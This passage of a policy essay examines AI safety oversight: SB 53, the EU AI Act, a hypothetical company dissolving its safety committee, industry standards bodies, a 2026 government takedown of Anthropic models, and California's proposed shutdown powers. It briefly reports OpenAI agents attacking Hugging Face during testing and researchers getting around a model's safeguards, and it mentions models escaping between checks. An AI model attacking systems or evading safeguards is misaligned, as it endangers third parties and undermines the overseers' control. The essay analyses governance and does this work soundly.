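The company writes its own framework, though, and can change it. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and explain why. SB 53 therefore makes a self-governance pledge legally binding until the company changes it. Under this law, Anthropic could still have replaced its promise to pause, as long as it published and explained the change.

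The framework must also describe the company's governance structures (California Legislative Analyst's Office, 2026). A company with a safety board would normally mention it there, but one that has never had a board can describe some other arrangement. SB 53 also bans materially misleading statements about compliance with the framework. The law lets only the attorney general sue for the fine, so users and members of a dissolved board cannot.

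SB 53 protects staff who assess the most serious risks if they report problems to the authorities, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Those developers must update their directors every quarter on reports made through the channel. A manager can still ignore a warning, but will find it harder to keep the board from hearing about it.

New York based much of its RAISE Act on California's SB 53. Illinois has passed its own law, SB 315. In Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*, Toner, the former OpenAI director, called the three states' laws a good first step. California isn't known to have fined anyone under SB 53, and Bonta's claims against OpenAI rest on older laws.

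#### Europe's stronger powers

Under the EU AI Act, a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue could have to pay a fine of $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. The European Commission can also require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, though it isn't known to have done this to any leading developer.

Just Security objects that the Act doesn't specify how much a company must reduce the risks or how to measure the reduction. The accompanying code of practice gives more detail. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, but Meta refused. Signatories agree to write a safety framework, follow it and keep it up to date. They should also assign oversight of the most serious risks to a board committee or another suitable independent body.

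The code comes closer to requiring a safety body than anything in the state laws. But signing it is voluntary, and a company can try to comply with the Act another way. A signatory could also replace a strong committee with a weaker one and argue that the new one still provides suitable oversight.

### A company quietly dissolves its committee

Suppose a publicly traded AI developer is based in California and incorporated in Delaware as a public benefit corporation. Its prospectus and safety framework both describe a committee of three directors that can delay releases. On June 1, the other directors vote to dissolve the committee. The company doesn't announce this and leaves the old framework on its website. On June 20, it releases a model that the committee had wanted to delay.

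#### Who must be told?

Under SB 53, the company would have until July 1 to publish a changed framework and explain the change, so the public might not learn about the decision until 11 days after the model came out. The company could argue that it was still within the deadline. But the attorney general could reply that the company never changed the published framework, so the old rules still applied on June 20 and the company broke them.

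The duty to tell investors depends on where the committee's powers were written down. If disbanding the committee required a change to the bylaws or charter, a listed company would normally have to report that change to the SEC within four business days. If the board created the committee by resolution, the company might not have to report anything right away. Its next annual proxy statement, the document sent to stockholders before they vote, would have to describe how the board oversees risk.

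The committee's three members could force an earlier announcement by resigning from the board. When a director of a listed company resigns over a disagreement about its policies, the company must report the circumstances within four business days and publicly file any letter the director wrote about it. No such rule applied to Axon's advisers, who had to publicize their resignations themselves.

If the company had signed the EU code, it would also have to send the European AI Office any updated framework within five business days. California's attorney general would have no general right to advance notice, though OpenAI negotiated an exception in its own agreement with the state.

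#### Who can sue, and what could a court order?

| Who sues | What they would argue | What they could win |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's attorney general | The company broke its framework and misled the public about it | Fines and an order to correct the claims |
| FTC | Customers relied on a false claim about oversight | An order to stop making the claim |
| SEC | The company misled investors after June 1 | Fines and an order against further violations |
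| People who bought shares after a misleading statement | The company deceived them and they lost money when the truth came out | Damages |
| Stockholders with a large enough stake | The directors failed to balance profit against the public benefit | An order to the directors, though a win is unlikely |
| A stockholder suing on the company's behalf | The directors made no honest effort to monitor a critical danger | Money paid back to the company |

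The last claim may be the most relevant to a safety board. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a suit against directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a deadly listeria outbreak. The stockholder alleged that the board had no committee for food safety and no regular way of discussing it. An AI company's directors would be in a similar position if they dissolved their only safety committee without replacing it.

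Directors could protect themselves fairly easily by having the full board review safety every quarter. The law requires an honest effort to monitor the danger, not a particular committee or a good decision. A stockholder would also usually have to wait for serious harm before suing, because the company has little to recover until then.

A judge probably wouldn't order the company to restore the committee on any of the grounds in the table. To get that order, someone would need a right to the committee itself, such as a contractual right or a class vote. A settlement might bring the committee back, though. In 2021 Boeing's directors settled a suit about their oversight of aircraft safety after two fatal crashes. The terms included $237.5 million from the directors' insurers and a commitment to appoint a board member with safety expertise.

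None of these lawsuits would be likely to force a recall of the model released on June 20. They could make the next company more careful about dissolving its committee, but the people this model endangered would need a government that could act within days.

### Evaluators inside the company

Some AI companies now support outside checks that could reveal a danger before anyone goes to court. In his September essay on slowing AI development, Amodei promised embedded evaluators "permanent, employee-level access" (quoted in ETV Bharat, *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027*, 2026). Evaluators inside the company can see a model during training and ask the engineers what went wrong, while a conventional auditor may receive only a finished report.

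Embedded evaluators can't halt a company's work unless someone gives them that power. Otherwise, if they found a dangerous model, they would have to persuade managers, alert the board or go public. Their contract would determine which they could do, and a confidentiality clause could mean severe penalties for going public.

The company can also end the arrangement. Anthropic has called the access permanent, but it made the commitment on its own. Unless the evaluators have a contract that prevents it, Anthropic could decline to renew their access or replace them with a friendlier organization. It could also keep the arrangement but exclude them from its most important projects.

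A law could prevent companies from going without an outside evaluator. In September, California was considering requiring companies to let independent organizations work inside them to verify their safety frameworks, according to *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026). Under that requirement, a company could still replace one evaluator with another.

### A standards body run by the industry

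Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a joint body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). They hope to start it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026).

SAFA would turn the companies' public promises into common standards, set rules for reporting incidents and accredit auditors. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), citing The Information, reported that its planners hadn't decided whether it should test models itself. Common standards could fill some of the gaps in the White House Accord's audits.

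*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three companies modeled the authority on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates stockbrokers in the United States. But FINRA's power comes from the law. Most firms that trade shares for the public have to join it, and it can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it and must approve most of its rules.

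SAFA would have none of this unless Congress or a state provided it. A company that disliked a ruling could leave and keep building models. If the three founders pay for SAFA, they could agree to close it, or any one of them could leave it short of money by withdrawing. A founder would be more reluctant to quit if large customers or insurers insisted on SAFA's approval.

SAFA's membership is another weakness. 李 reports that the planners didn't expect SAFA to evaluate models from Meta or many open-source developers at first. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, thinks each company should be responsible for its own products. Some people in the industry also worry that three large companies could write standards that keep smaller rivals out.

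Candidates for SAFA's scientific adviser include Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, and Beth Barnes, who runs the evaluation group METR. Both know the subject well, but Christiano would help set standards for a company whose releases he already reviews, and Barnes could advise the body that decides which auditors, possibly including METR, are good enough.

The companies first hoped for something with more authority. The White House considered a joint public-private regulator and drafted an executive order. The plan stalled after Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly opposed it, and officials told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves. The administration has since gone ahead with its voluntary accord. On December 3 the signatories agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and said they would aim to have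 an independent board committee meet by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

### When a government stops a model

In June 2026 the US government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Amazon researchers had found that they could get around Fable's safeguards and obtain information about software security flaws, and Amazon took its concerns to officials. The Commerce Department then barred foreign nationals from using the models, and Anthropic took them offline for everyone.

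The government's action was faster than any safety board or court is likely to be, and it showed that a company's own view of a model doesn't have to be final. But the government used export controls, which exist to keep sensitive technology from foreigners, because it had no established procedure for judging whether a model was safe enough to release.

#### Was the danger real?

Anthropic called the flaws minor and said rival models could reveal the same information without any trick. Dozens of security executives signed a letter describing the ability as normal for a model that writes secure code. Chris Wysopal, who signed it, warned that withdrawing such models also hurts people who use them to find and fix flaws in their own software. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*, quotes him as complaining that "there's nothing open and public about how we are determining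 this."

The critics may be wrong about the danger, since they may not have seen everything the officials had. But 90 minutes left little time to compare Fable with other models or hear Anthropic's side. A short restriction, followed by a published technical review, would have let the government act quickly and still correct a mistake.

Politics made the decision harder to trust. The government had blacklisted Anthropic in March during a dispute over military use of its AI. After the models went offline, the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, boasted that events kept proving his department right to throw the company out. Amazon also had mixed interests, because it owned part of Anthropic but sold rival models. None of this proves bad faith, but outsiders can't rule it out without a published standard or reasons for the decision.

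Toner wants a government agency with enough technical skill to understand how companies build and test their models. She thinks checks tied to a release tend to be rushed, because a company loses money while it waits. She suggests assessing each company's most capable models every quarter instead, whether or not the company plans to release them.

Just Security prefers a power to pause models before release, partly because it wouldn't interfere with research. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing, so a power that began at release would have come too late. Toner's regular checks are more likely to catch that kind of danger, although a model could still escape between checks.

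#### California's proposed shutdown orders

On November 18, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that would let California order the shutdown of a dangerous model. They would also have the state set minimum safety standards, and it could limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI. The state's Government Operations Agency wrote the recommendations after consulting four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026).

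UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes how an order would work:

1. Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of a model.
2. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that could deal with the threat.
3. The order would take effect immediately, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it.
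4. The state would have to lift the order once the immediate danger had passed.
5. The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate and update its safety guidance.

These rules answer several complaints about the June withdrawal. A judge could hear the company's objections, and the state would have to look for a less drastic measure than withdrawing a model from everyone. But the hearing might come days after the shutdown, and until then customers could lose a service they depended on. If the state had to wait for the judge, a dangerous model could keep running for those days. Immediate orders are easier to justify if they expire quickly unless a court extends them.

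Officials could still misuse the power. Newsom will soon leave office, and many people expect him to run for president. A governor in his position might shut down an unpopular company's model to look decisive, or spare a company that employs many voters. The requirement for compelling evidence helps only if judges can understand the evidence and are willing to question it.

An order also has to be technically possible to carry out. The report proposes requiring large developers to show that they can shut down their models in an emergency. That can work for a model running on the company's own computers, but once the company has published a model's weights, other people can copy them, and no order to the company can retrieve every copy.

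#### Who checks the auditors?

The recommendations rely heavily on independent auditors to find dangerous models. Auditors have a reason not to upset companies that choose and pay them. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs, as quoted in Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Even without a threat, an auditor can guess that a harsh report might lose it the next contract.

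California's experts suggest licensing auditors and revoking the licenses of those who lack independence or skill. They also suggest that the state consider assigning auditors to companies. Assignment would do more to prevent lenient audits, since under licensing alone a company could still choose the most lenient auditor on the list and reward it with more work. Auditors would also have to give state regulators their unredacted findings, so managers couldn't keep a bad result to themselves.

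Companies would also have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of the current 15 days. Whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees, which would have covered people such as the researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026, if they had information about serious risks.

None of this is law yet. Legislators can introduce bills when they return on December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers. Anthropic said it was encouraged by the report's ideas on independent evaluation.

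State powers may not last. According to Just Security, the Trump administration is seeking to override state regulation of advanced AI through its national AI policy, published in March 2026. If Congress agreed, California could lose both the shutdown power its governor wants and the law that makes companies follow their own frameworks.
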